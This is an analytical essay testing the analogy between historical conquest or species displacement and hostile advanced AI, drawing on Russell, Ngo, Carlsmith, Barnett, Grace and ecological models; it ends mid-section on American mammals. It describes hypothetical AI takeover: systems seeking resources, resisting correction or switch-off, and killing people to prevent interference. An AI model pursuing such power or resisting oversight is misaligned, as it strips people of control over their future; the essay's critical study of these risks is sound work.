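# Is conquest a good analogy for hostile advanced AI?

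## The argument from conquest and how to test an analogy

The argument from conquest is that a much more capable artificial intelligence (AI) would subdue humanity, because more capable species and civilisations have subdued weaker ones. People who make it point to the great apes, whose survival now depends on human restraint, or to the peoples of the Americas and Australia after Europeans landed. They have in mind a future AI system, or a large population of systems, that outdoes people at most of the skills they use to run the world, such as science, engineering, planning, persuasion and war. People in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping such systems from causing harm, use the comparison both as a reason for worry and as a quick way to explain the worry to outsiders.

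People who argue from conquest reason from a case they know (the source case, a past conquest) to one they don't (the target case, advanced AI). A disanalogy is a difference between the two cases that affects whether the conclusion carries over. Everyone agrees that an AI differs from a Spanish army in many ways, but people disagree about which of those differences are disanalogies.

### Four premises

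In conversation the argument often shrinks to a single thought, roughly that the stronger side wins. A full version needs four premises:

1. AI will be far more capable than humans.
2. AI and humans will want incompatible things.
3. The AI will have a motive to act on that conflict.
4. Force or dispossession will serve the AI better than a settlement.

So AI will subdue humanity, where "subdue" covers extinction, subjection and a permanent loss of control over the future.

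Premise 1 is that there is a capability gap, a large difference in two parties' power to get what they want. Such a gap can come from intelligence, technology, numbers or organisation, so a party can be ahead in one respect and behind in another. A gap alone is not enough to create a threat. People are far more capable than lichen, for example, but mostly leave it alone.

Premise 2 adds a clash between the two sides, usually over resources such as land, energy, raw materials or computing power. A clash can ruin the weaker side without any fighting. Displacement is the decline or extinction of one population because another takes the resources the first needs, with or without violence. Much of what people loosely call conquest, especially in nature, is displacement.

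Premise 3 is about motive. A hostile AI here means one that acts against human interests on purpose, either from a drive to dominate or because humans stand in the way of another goal. These two motives need different evidence. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else, which is how most people want money. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If the thesis is true, premise 3 doesn't require an AI to want power for its own sake. If it is false, the drive for power must have another source. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper in the philosophy of science, makes the worry conditional on superior minds having a human-like desire for domination and resources.

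Humans and other animals got that desire from natural selection, in which a population changes because its members vary in traits that they pass on and that affect how well they reproduce. Over many generations, natural selection favoured creatures that looked after themselves and competed for what was scarce. The best-known objection to the whole argument is that AI systems did not arise that way. Their history looks more like domestication, a form of selection in which people choose which variants are copied based on the traits they want.

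Popular versions of the argument most often leave out premise 4. Fighting uses up resources and is risky even for the stronger side, so two parties with opposed interests usually have some bargain available that both would prefer to a fight. One reason such bargains fail is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break the deal. This might give an AI a reason to attack now if it expects people to switch it off next year, or give people a reason to attack now if they expect the AI to be unbeatable by then.

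Splitting the argument into premises also shows how quickly doubts about them add up. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). That is still alarming, but it is far from the near-certainty that "the stronger side wins" suggests. The 41% also excludes any other routes to disaster.

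### From Butler's letter to superintelligence

Comparisons between machines and evolving species are almost as old as Darwin's theory. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, presents one that the botanist Asa Gray made in 1860 as perhaps the first in print. Three years later, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humanity as ruler of the earth. He answered that people were building it themselves, and he thought it was only a question of time before machines ruled.

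Yet there is hardly any conquest in the letter. Butler predicted that humans would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to humans, and would probably live better for it, because the machines would need people to feed them, mend them and build their young. "Our interests are inseparable from theirs," he wrote, though he added that this dependence might end if machines ever developed reproductive organs of their own. He therefore granted premise 1 but rejected premise 2 for as long as the machines needed us. The only war in the letter is one by humans against machines, in its closing call, at least half in jest, to destroy every machine at once. Butler also remarked that usefulness to man had played the same part in the development of machines as natural selection plays in that of plants and animals, which is an early form of the domestication comparison.

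H. G. Wells added violence to the analogy in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). Near the start, his narrator asks readers not to judge the Martian invaders too harshly, and reminds them that European settlers had exterminated the Tasmanians within fifty years. (In fact, colonisation killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians but not all, and their descendants live there today.) Wells's Martians come from a cooling planet and need a warmer one, so the plot satisfies premises 2 and 3. The Martians win every important battle but then die of bacterial infection, a warning about premise 1 that people who cite the book tend to forget.

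Stephen Hawking made the same comparison in a 2010 television series, saying that a visit from aliens might go as Columbus's landing went for Native Americans. Like Wells, he was talking about living things from elsewhere, which would presumably have their own evolutionary past. Extending the comparison from aliens to AI is a separate step, and writers often make it casually. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that building superhuman AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves. Matthew Barnett (2024) collected this remark and nine others like it in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*.

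Other writers replaced the alien with a rival species. In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec compared robots to the superior competitors that drive native animals extinct, and Joy (2000) took up the theme of humans as an endangered species in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*. This version is now called the "second species" argument, and AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a small research group, gathers several statements of it, including Russell's "gorilla problem". Addressing premise 1, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in 2015 why the chimpanzees had not flicked humanity's off switch, and answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, which a superintelligence would do even better. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that two species which both want to be dominant are going to have conflict. His statement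 combines premises 2 and 3 and assumes that the AI would want dominance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not rely on such a wish in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect training to produce systems with strange goals that nobody chose, and these systems to kill people either as a by-product of pursuing those goals or to keep people from interfering. Their argument depends mainly on instrumental convergence and on an extreme form of premise 4, that humans would have nothing to offer that the AI could not get more easily without them.

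*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by Katja Grace and Nathan Young (2024), gives the neatest short statement of the argument: humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities, so another "species" with abilities superior to ours would dominate humans in the same way. AI will in effect be such a species, so it will dominate humans. These steps all concern premise 1. What the two sides want, why the stronger would act and why it would not reach a settlement are left implicit in the phrase "in the same way". One of the counterarguments that Grace and Young list challenges that part of the argument: powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today, but they do not wipe them out, and most colonised countries have eventually regained independence.

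### What makes an analogy good

Philosophers have a fairly settled vocabulary for reasoning by analogy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed writing an analogy as a table, with the source in one column and the target in the other. She used three terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy contains the features both cases are known to share, and the negative analogy contains the known differences. The neutral analogy contains features of the source that are not yet known to be present or absent in the target. Any feature one hopes to infer about the target starts out in the neutral analogy.

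Suppose the gearbox of a neighbour's car fails after five years, and Anna wonders whether to expect the same of hers. Her car is the same model from the same year, and these similarities are the positive analogy. The neighbour's car is red and Anna's is blue, and the neighbour tows a caravan over the Alps every summer while Anna tows nothing. These differences are the negative analogy. Whether the two gearboxes came from the same batch is neutral, because Anna has not checked.

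Anna can't tell whether her own gearbox is likely to fail by counting the similarities between the cars and subtracting the differences. The colour is irrelevant, and whether the caravan matters depends on why the neighbour's gearbox failed. If towing wore it out, Anna can relax, however many other features the cars share. If the batch was faulty, the caravan doesn't matter and she should check her serial number.

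Hesse built this thought into her conditions for a sound analogy. In the source, the shared features must be causally tied to the feature one wants to infer, and the target must not be known to lack any of the source's essential properties or causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal condition as on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed from them that metal points would attract lightning as they attract the fluid. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction, but he was right, and he ended by asking for an experiment to test his guess.

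Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposes a slightly looser test in his book *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). There must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the conclusion, and reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. In practical matters, the connection is usually causal. The analogy fails if there is even one known difference that would break the connection.

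For the argument from conquest, the table looks roughly like this.

| Feature | Past conquests | Advanced AI | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large capability gap | Yes, in at least some respects | Yes, if premise 1 is true | Positive, if premise 1 is true |
| Both sides need the same scarce things | Usually | Not known | Neutral |
| Stronger side descends from successful competitors | Yes | No | Negative |
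| Weaker side built and trained the stronger | No | Yes | Negative |
| Stronger side does better by force than by a deal | Sometimes | Not known | Neutral |

Conquest and hostile AI differ in two ways that may or may not matter to the analogy. The first is the origin of the stronger party's motives. If a capability gap and a shared need for resources are enough to cause conquest, this difference hardly matters. If conquerors acted on appetites that natural selection gave them, it undermines the inference from conquest to AI. The second difference is that builders shape the AI, an advantage no conquered people had over its conquerors. That could make the AI less dangerous than a conqueror, but builders could also shape it badly and trust it too soon.

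More examples of conquest do little to settle this. Supporters of the argument can cite cases from Mexico, Tasmania and the fossil record, and one textbook guideline in the encyclopedia's list is that a conclusion is stronger when several analogies support it. But all these cases have the same entry in the third row. Anna would likewise learn little from a hundred neighbours with broken gearboxes if they all towed caravans.

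### Three uses of the comparison

How much an analogy must prove depends on its purpose. The most modest purpose is to show that something is possible. The encyclopedia distinguishes analogies meant to show that a hypothesis deserves investigation from those meant to give it a probability, and past conquests serve the first purpose well. They are counterexamples to the claim that large numbers, or long possession of the land, protect a population from a more capable newcomer.

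Estimating how likely an outcome is requires far more of an analogy, because the source cases have to work as a sample. A sample of conquests is useless for this, since the stronger side conquered in every one. The right sample would be encounters between parties with a large capability gap, including those in which the stronger side traded, settled, lost interest or never noticed the weaker one. Barnett makes the general point that using an analogy to supply a base rate requires a deliberate search through all the relevant examples, including those that don't fit the picture the analogy is meant to evoke.

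The third use is illustration, where a speaker who has reached a conclusion by other means picks a vivid case to convey it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith does something close to this. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he calls the second species argument "very far from airtight logic" but says he likes it as an intuition pump when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. An illustration can mislead, but it cannot be refuted in the way an argument can, because showing that AI is unlike Cortés does not weaken the speaker's actual reasons for the conclusion.

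Barnett's central complaint is that analogies offered for one purpose end up serving another. His main example is a remark by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but may still tear your face off once it is grown. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepts the chimpanzee as a way to show that a well-raised animal could turn on its owner, but he sees no strong reason to prefer it to the dog if the aim is to show that this is likely, or to give people a working model of AI. The conclusion then depends on the choice of animal, and the audience leaves with a detailed picture of AI that nobody has argued for. He would rather people argue from the details of how AI systems work.

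The post started a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Some readers made the same charge against Barnett. He had described his own expectations in a passage that he labelled as a picture and not an argument, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", work alongside people and befriend them. These readers saw this as an analogy with children or immigrants, which was harder to challenge than an open comparison because it was unstated. One reply under the post made a similar complaint about his phrase "straightforward extrapolation", arguing that extrapolating from present trends without an explicit model is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps".

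Critics of the retriever analogy pointed out that humans have domesticated a tiny minority of species, so a friendly dog is arguably a more carefully picked example than a chimpanzee. But the rarity of domestication matters only if AI resembles an animal drawn at random from the wild. Developers keep adjusting a model towards the behaviour they want, which is closer to breeding dogs than to adopting a chimpanzee. That still doesn't settle which analogy is better, because the answer depends on how far training shapes what a system wants, the sort of detailed question Barnett was asking for. The most practical suggestion in the thread was to present analogies in pairs, with an opposite one beside the favourite and an explanation of where between them AI is likely to fall.

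### Does the argument persuade anyone?

There is a little evidence on whether arguments about AI risk persuade people, which is a separate question from whether they are sound. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes four small polls of the American public, with about 570 people in all and 500 in the main poll. Participants first estimated how likely it is that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments came from the list that includes the second species argument. The eleventh, a control, had the same heading about a threat to humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

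In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same probability before and after, 20% went up and 15% went down. The average rose by about 1.3% from a starting mean of 24% (the median was 11%). The arguments that raised it most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand: people with clashing values gaining more power, dangerous tools spreading, and events moving too fast to control. The second species argument was in the next group, with the other arguments about dangerous new agents. All eleven arguments, including the control, scored between 2 and 3 for how compelling they were.

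These results are weak evidence. Grace and Young call the poll "small and scrappy" and say they did no careful error checking. Five hundred people split among eleven arguments is about 45 readers for each. At the average rates, nine of those readers would raise their estimate and seven would lower it, which is too few to rank one argument above the next with any confidence. The control gives even more reason for doubt, because the case for AI music had the third-highest score for being compelling, though it was third from the bottom at raising the probability. In the first, smaller poll, where counterarguments appeared under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it.

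An earlier experiment also had noisy results. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), a blog post about a test of several essays on AI risk, reports little evidence that any essay persuaded better than the rest. Readers were less resistant than the blogger had expected to the claims that AI will eventually become superintelligent and that a war with a superintelligent AI would go very badly for humans. They were more doubtful about a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap from human-level AI to something far beyond it.

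## Why humans dominate gorillas and other animals

The great apes are the most popular example in the argument from conquest, although humans never conquered them in the ordinary sense. Gorillas declined because of hunting, farming, mining and disease, and those that remain live where people let them. The two best-known versions of the comparison are based on this dependence on humans, and neither requires the stronger side to attack.

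### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, starts from the thought that making something smarter than yourself could be a bad idea. He writes that humans control their surroundings and other species because of their intelligence, so the idea of something more intelligent, whether a robot or an alien, makes people queasy. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines.

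Russell looks for a more specific reason than the gorillas' fate to think that better AI might turn out badly. If unease were all we had to go on, he says, the only plausible response would be to ban human-level AI. He thinks a ban is unlikely, because the technology could be worth thousands of trillions of dollars and much of the research consists of people doing mathematics on whiteboards. He finds his reason in the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. People give machines objectives that leave out things they care about, and a capable enough machine achieves the objective anyway. In one of his examples, people ask a system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it induces tumours in every living person so that it can test its drugs on all of them. The system needs no ill will to do this. In the Edge interview *Defining Intelligence*,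 Russell says the film plot in which machines become conscious and start to hate us is completely misleading.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave the second species argument its most careful form. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for systems with broad cognitive skills, and argues in four steps:

1. People will build AIs that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
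2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, because many kinds of training reinforce goal-directed behaviour and the goals will sometimes widen in scope.
3. The goals will by default conflict with what people want, because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. How readily they would do so depends on the speed of AI development, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people constrain them, and how well people cooperate.

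Ngo is most confident in step 1, followed by steps 4, 3 and 2, in each case assuming the earlier steps hold. He admits that his arguments about goals may rely too much on treating AIs like people. Humanity could reach the outcome he describes by losing a war or by handing AIs one decision after another.

Neither version includes premise 4 of the argument from conquest, that force would serve the AI better than a settlement. They hardly need that premise to establish dependence. If the stronger side can rewrite a settlement whenever it likes, the weaker side depends on the stronger side even while the settlement holds.

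Ngo also separates how likely the argument is to be right from how seriously to take it. He borrows an example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land some time in the next century. People might doubt the message, or doubt that the aliens were hostile, and still think the matter deserved a great deal of work. But Ngo warns against applying this reasoning to a risk far below 1%. He thinks that if the probability were that low, something would probably be wrong with the basic concepts, and researchers should fix that first.

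### Is intelligence the reason?

Both versions depend on the claim that humans control other species because humans are more intelligent. This pattern is hard to find among other animals. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. Similarly, Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Either humans crossed some threshold that chimpanzees did not, or raw intelligence is only part of the explanation.

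It is also unclear which abilities should count. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees. He adds that this does not help the chimpanzees. The reply works against Kelly, but it also shows that a species can be better at one cognitive skill without gaining power from it. To predict what a superhuman AI could do, one needs to know which skills gave humans their power.

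In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their success mainly to cumulative culture: people learn from one another, keep what works and add to it, until a group has tools and techniques that none of its members could have invented alone. He gives the example of European explorers who had large brains and good equipment but lacked local knowledge. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but without the preparation that the Yandruwandha used to make it safe. Both men died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

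Some experimental evidence supports this too. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better on social tasks, especially copying a solution that someone had shown them. Children that young are still developing, and they may find it easier than apes do to learn from a human experimenter, so the tests can't show that adults have no other advantage.

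The timing also supports the cultural explanation. People have had brains about as large as ours for some 300,000 years, but for nearly all of that time they were no threat to gorillas as a species. They became a threat through guns, roads, mines and a population in the billions, all of which depend on accumulated knowledge and cooperation among strangers. Still, intelligence and culture are complementary explanations. Henrich himself thinks that they evolved together, with cultural knowledge favouring brains that were better at acquiring it. Chimpanzees have had just as long to build up a culture but have built up very little.

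Carlsmith calls the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because a single human, unaided and uneducated, would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He also notes that human control over other species still has limits, and that the most powerful human actors have always been groups with technology. He thinks that failing to distinguish individuals from groups, or intelligence from culture, could mislead people about AI.

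### Could AI systems have a culture?

AI systems would probably have both culture and cooperation, which may be what made humans dominant. If so, an intelligent machine without them might be about as dangerous as an intelligent human alone on a desert island. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they begin with much of what people took thousands of years to work out. Developers can copy a trained system at little cost, and Carlsmith adds that information passes more easily between artificial systems than between brains, and that non-human agents can also form groups and invent technology. A company staffed only by AI would also be free of the limits of human ability and the influence of human values, both of which restrain human companies.

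Copies of an AI do not automatically cooperate. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo describes a possible trade-off in training between making individual AIs more intelligent and running more copies to teach them to cooperate on a larger scale. Developers could also encourage or discourage detailed communication between the copies. On this view, the size and organisation of an AI population are partly design choices, unlike those of early human populations.

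AI systems mostly lack the part of culture that exists outside text: factories, legal title, supply chains and people's habit of obeying institutions. Humans have these and are giving AI systems access to more of them. Henrich's account therefore weakens the slogan that the smarter species wins, but it offers little reassurance about AI. If he is right, the danger depends less on how clever a single machine is than on how many there are, how well they work together and what people let them run.

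Ngo also attributes human success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which, he says, humans would not have got anywhere. The gorilla comparison gives no reason to expect that drive in a machine, so the argument needs a separate reason to expect it.

### What happened to the gorillas

Shah writes in *Can We Really Control AI?* that gorillas' existence is "very much driven by human will", but humans have wanted different things. Most of the world's gorillas are western lowland gorillas, which live in the forests of west and central Africa. *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees in Western Equatorial Africa*, a 2018 paper by Samantha Strindberg and colleagues, estimated that there were about 360,000 of them in 2013 and that the number was falling by almost 3% a year. It gives the main causes as hunting, disease and the state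 of the forest. In 2002 and 2003, Ebola killed around 5,000 gorillas in one part of the Republic of Congo alone.

Grauer's gorilla, a subspecies in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, declined faster. Researchers estimated its population at about 17,000 in the mid-1990s and under 4,000 twenty years later, after civil war brought armed groups and miners into the forest who hunted for meat. A later survey raised the estimate to about 6,800.

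Mountain gorillas did better. In the early 1980s only about 250 remained in the Virunga mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet. A 2015–16 count found 604 there, and a 2018 count found 459 in the other population, around Bwindi in Uganda, which gives the usual total of 1,063. Rangers patrol against poachers and remove snares, vets treat sick and injured animals, and tourists pay for much of this work. A permit to spend an hour with a gorilla group in Rwanda costs a foreign visitor $1,500. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins et al., 2011) compared groups that were used to people, and so got daily protection and veterinary care, with groups that were not. Over about four decades, the groups used to people grew by around 4% a year, while the others shrank slightly.

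Humans all have the same advantage in capability over gorillas, so that advantage cannot explain why people treat gorillas so differently. A hunter who shoots a gorilla for meat harms it on purpose, though he has nothing against it. A farmer who clears a hillside may cause gorillas to decline as a side effect, without ever seeing the ones that fed there. A tourist with a cough may infect gorillas despite wishing them well. A ranger works to keep them alive. People's goals explain much of the difference, along with what they know and what the gorillas' land is worth to them.

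The gorilla case therefore strongly supports Russell's claim about dependence but gives little support to a prediction of attack. The gorillas' recovery offers only limited reassurance. It covers about a thousand animals, came after people had almost wiped them out, and happened because enough humans want gorillas to stay alive. Even protected gorillas have no say in where the park's boundaries are. Humans in the same position would have lost the autonomy Russell asks about, even if they received good medical care.

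### Gorillas did not design humans

The clearest difference is that gorillas did not create humans; both species descend from a common ancestor. Carlsmith gives this difference more weight than the examples of chimpanzees and mice. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and give them power. He adds that whether this control will be good enough is a further question.

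Russell acknowledges this difference in the Edge interview, where he says that the comparisons with gorillas and with alien civilisations are "not exact", because gorillas did not consciously design humans and we would not be designing the aliens. His diagnosis of the problem takes the difference into account. If the danger comes from badly stated objectives, people create it themselves when they design the AI, as Midas did when he chose his wish. Being the designer helps them only if they can state what they want or notice the mistake in time.

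Designers of present systems are in one way worse off than the people in the Midas story, who put in the wrong objective, because they don't know what objective, if any, their systems have. In an interview with CNN (2023), Russell said that we don't know how language models work or whether they have learned internal goals. He added that training makes them imitate text by humans who had purposes, so the natural result is an entity with similar kinds of goals. This is a fair reply to the view that building a system means understanding it. But ignorance about a system's goals is not evidence that they are bad, and imitating people would presumably pass on some of their kindness along with their ambition.

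Russell also thinks AI designers could make much better use of their ability to shape the machines, an ability gorillas never had over humans. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make them more controllable and deferential. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist correction, while one that is unsure what people want can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing something wrong.

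In a 2026 podcast conversation that Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell says that people might coexist with advanced AI indefinitely, and even flourish, if they learn to build in safety from the beginning. But he thinks there is a danger point before people lose control, when the time left becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people he talks to say that this point has passed, and people in the companies tell him that they don't know how to solve the problem and are not really working on it. These are second-hand reports of private conversations, and the companies do publish safety research, so the remark about not working on the problem can hardly be true of everyone there. Still, the reports bear on the right question, which is how much influence designers will have over AI. The gorilla comparison can't settle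 that question, though it can illustrate what it is like to have no influence over a more capable species.

### Mothers, infants and Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, makes a more general comparison. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he asked how many examples people knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He could think of only one, a baby controlling its mother, and said that evolution had put a lot of work into making that possible. At a conference in Las Vegas the following August, he drew on this example to propose that developers try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that the systems care about people even after becoming more powerful.

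This survey of cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly every example of a large gap in intelligence on Earth has humans on the upper side. Counting gorillas, cows and dolphins separately mostly counts one case many times. Where the gap is smaller, less intelligent people often direct more intelligent ones, as when ministers direct cleverer civil servants or heirs hire fund managers. Hinton could reply that these are all humans, with laws and police to enforce the arrangement, and that a superintelligence would be further ahead of us than any civil servant is of a minister. That seems right, but both the everyday examples and the animal examples still differ from the case he cares about, because in none of them did the less intelligent party design the more intelligent one.

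A baby is only a partial exception, since it can get its mother to feed it at three in the morning but doesn't decide where the family lives. Its influence depends on her concern for it, which natural selection produced because children with neglectful mothers were less likely to survive and pass on their genes. AI training has no such link between care and survival by default, so engineers would have to produce that concern by other means. A mother devoted to her own child may also do little for anyone else's, so it would matter a great deal whom the AI regarded as its child.

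Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, rejected Hinton's framing and called for human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection is close to Russell's worry about autonomy, since even a well-loved infant is not in charge of its life. But Hinton's proposal at least aims to make the stronger party care what happens to the weaker, which is what made the difference for mountain gorillas.

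### Why humans do not trade with ants

A stronger party might spare a weaker one because it finds it useful, not only because it cares about it. When someone suggests that advanced AI would trade with humans instead of killing them, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants. People who say this seem to assume that ants have nothing we want, or that we could take whatever they have. Grace (2023) thinks this is broadly wrong. Ants could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, dig tunnels, deliver glue to cracks or look for smoke inside walls. Humans can't get most of this by force, because killing ants wouldn't get the work done.

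Grace estimates a wage for ants. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She infers from how fast meat ants strip a carcass that a colony can move about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than 50 grams. The colony could therefore sweep the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. She says the figures are rough, but sweeping is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

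In her view, the deal fails because we can't communicate with ants. We can't tell them what we would like done or that we would give them something in return, and they may lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise for five minutes. Even a little communication would help. If people could let ants know that they would get a plate of honey in the garden if they left the house and be killed if they stayed, both sides would gain. AI systems can talk to us, so the main obstacle to trade with ants would not apply.

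Trade between humans and honeyguides fits her explanation. In northern Mozambique, Yao honey-hunters call to these wild birds, which lead them to bees' nests. The hunters open the nests and take the honey, and the birds eat the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016) that the traditional call gave hunters a 54% chance of finding a nest with a bird's help, compared with 17% for other sounds. The birds are far weaker and less intelligent than people, but they have something people want and a way to signal it.

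Grace acknowledges a weakness in her comparison, which is that ants can do many things that humans can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything humans do. She replies that this need not happen at the same time as AI becomes very powerful, and that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way, which saves the stronger side the effort of killing it. That offer has little value if killing is easy, or if the stronger side wants the land and the weaker has nowhere else to go. Trade also has to remain useful to both sides. In parts of Africa where people now buy sugar and no longer hunt for wild honey, the honeyguides have largely stopped guiding them.

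## How one species displaces another

If two populations live on the same food and one gets most of it, the other shrinks, even if neither notices the other. This kind of displacement requires only premises 1 and 2 of the argument from conquest (a capability gap and a clash over resources). The objection that a machine would have no reason to hate us therefore does not rule it out.

In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently developed a simple model of competition between species. It is useful here because it separates how well a species does by itself from how much its needs overlap with its rival's, a distinction that the phrase "superior competitor" obscures.

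### The Lotka–Volterra model

A species living alone multiplies quickly while food is plentiful, slows down as food runs short, and levels off at the largest number its surroundings can support, its carrying capacity. A second species that eats some of the same food takes up part of that room. The equations for the two species are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

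- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which they change over time, t.
- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per individual when there is no crowding.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers each species would reach alone.
- a₁₂ is the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1, measured in members of species 1. If a₁₂ is 0.5, two members of species 2 take up as much of species 1's room as one more member of species 1 would. a₂₁ is the effect of one member of species 1 on species 2.

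Suppose K₁ is 1,000, K₂ is 800, a₁₂ is 0.5 and a₂₁ is 0.9. A full population of 1,000 from species 1 takes up as much of species 2's room as 900 members of species 2 would, but species 2 only has room for 800. Its remaining members can't replace themselves, and it dies out.

If a₂₁ is lowered to 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the same 1,000 members of species 1 take up only 600 of species 2's 800 places, so a small group of species 2 can grow. Species 1 can also recover from low numbers, because 800 members of species 2 take up only 400 of its 1,000 places. Both populations stop changing when N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 1,000 and N₂ + 0.6N₁ = 800, which gives about 857 for species 1 and 286 for species 2.

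Species 1 is equally good at living off the land in both cases. Species 2 survives in one of them because the two species' needs overlap less, though its population ends up about a third of what it would be alone. The growth rates affect how quickly this happens but not which species survive.

However, a species with a large enough carrying capacity can displace another even if their overlap is small. With these values of K₂ and a₁₂, species 2 dies out whenever a₂₁ × K₁ is more than 800. If a₂₁ is 0.6, species 1 needs a carrying capacity above 1,333 to drive out species 2. If a₂₁ is only 0.01, it needs more than 80,000. Species 1 can grow without limit and do no harm only if a₂₁ is zero. A small overlap can therefore reassure readers who expect AI to stay about as large as today's software industry, but not those who expect it to grow ten-thousandfold.

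If each species limits the other's growth more than its own (in this example, a₁₂ above 1.25 and a₂₁ above 0.8), whichever has a big enough head start keeps the other out.

In the early 1930s the Russian biologist Georgii Gause tested these ideas on single-celled animals in glass tubes. *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* each did well alone, but when he grew them together on the same bacteria, *aurelia* eliminated *caudatum*. *Caudatum* could live with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, which fed mostly on yeast at the bottom of the tube. Results like these led to the competitive exclusion principle, that two species can't coexist indefinitely if they have identical niches, a niche being roughly the set of resources and conditions a species needs.

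The principle is harder to apply outside a test tube. Dozens of species of plankton share the few nutrients in a lake, apparently because weather, currents and predators keep changing the conditions before any one species can displace the others. The basic model leaves out all of these, along with disease, migration, learning and intelligence. In theory, when several species compete for one scarce resource, the one that can survive on the least of it wins, regardless of its intelligence.

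### North and South American mammals

Moravec based his forecast for robots on what he took to be a case of competitive exclusion. In the passage that Joy reprints, he writes that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors" and offers the mammals of the Americas as his example. In his account, sea separated the two continents ten million years ago, and South America was full of marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. After the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals from the north, which had slightly more effective metabolisms and reproductive and nervous systems, eliminated almost all of the marsupials in a few thousand years.

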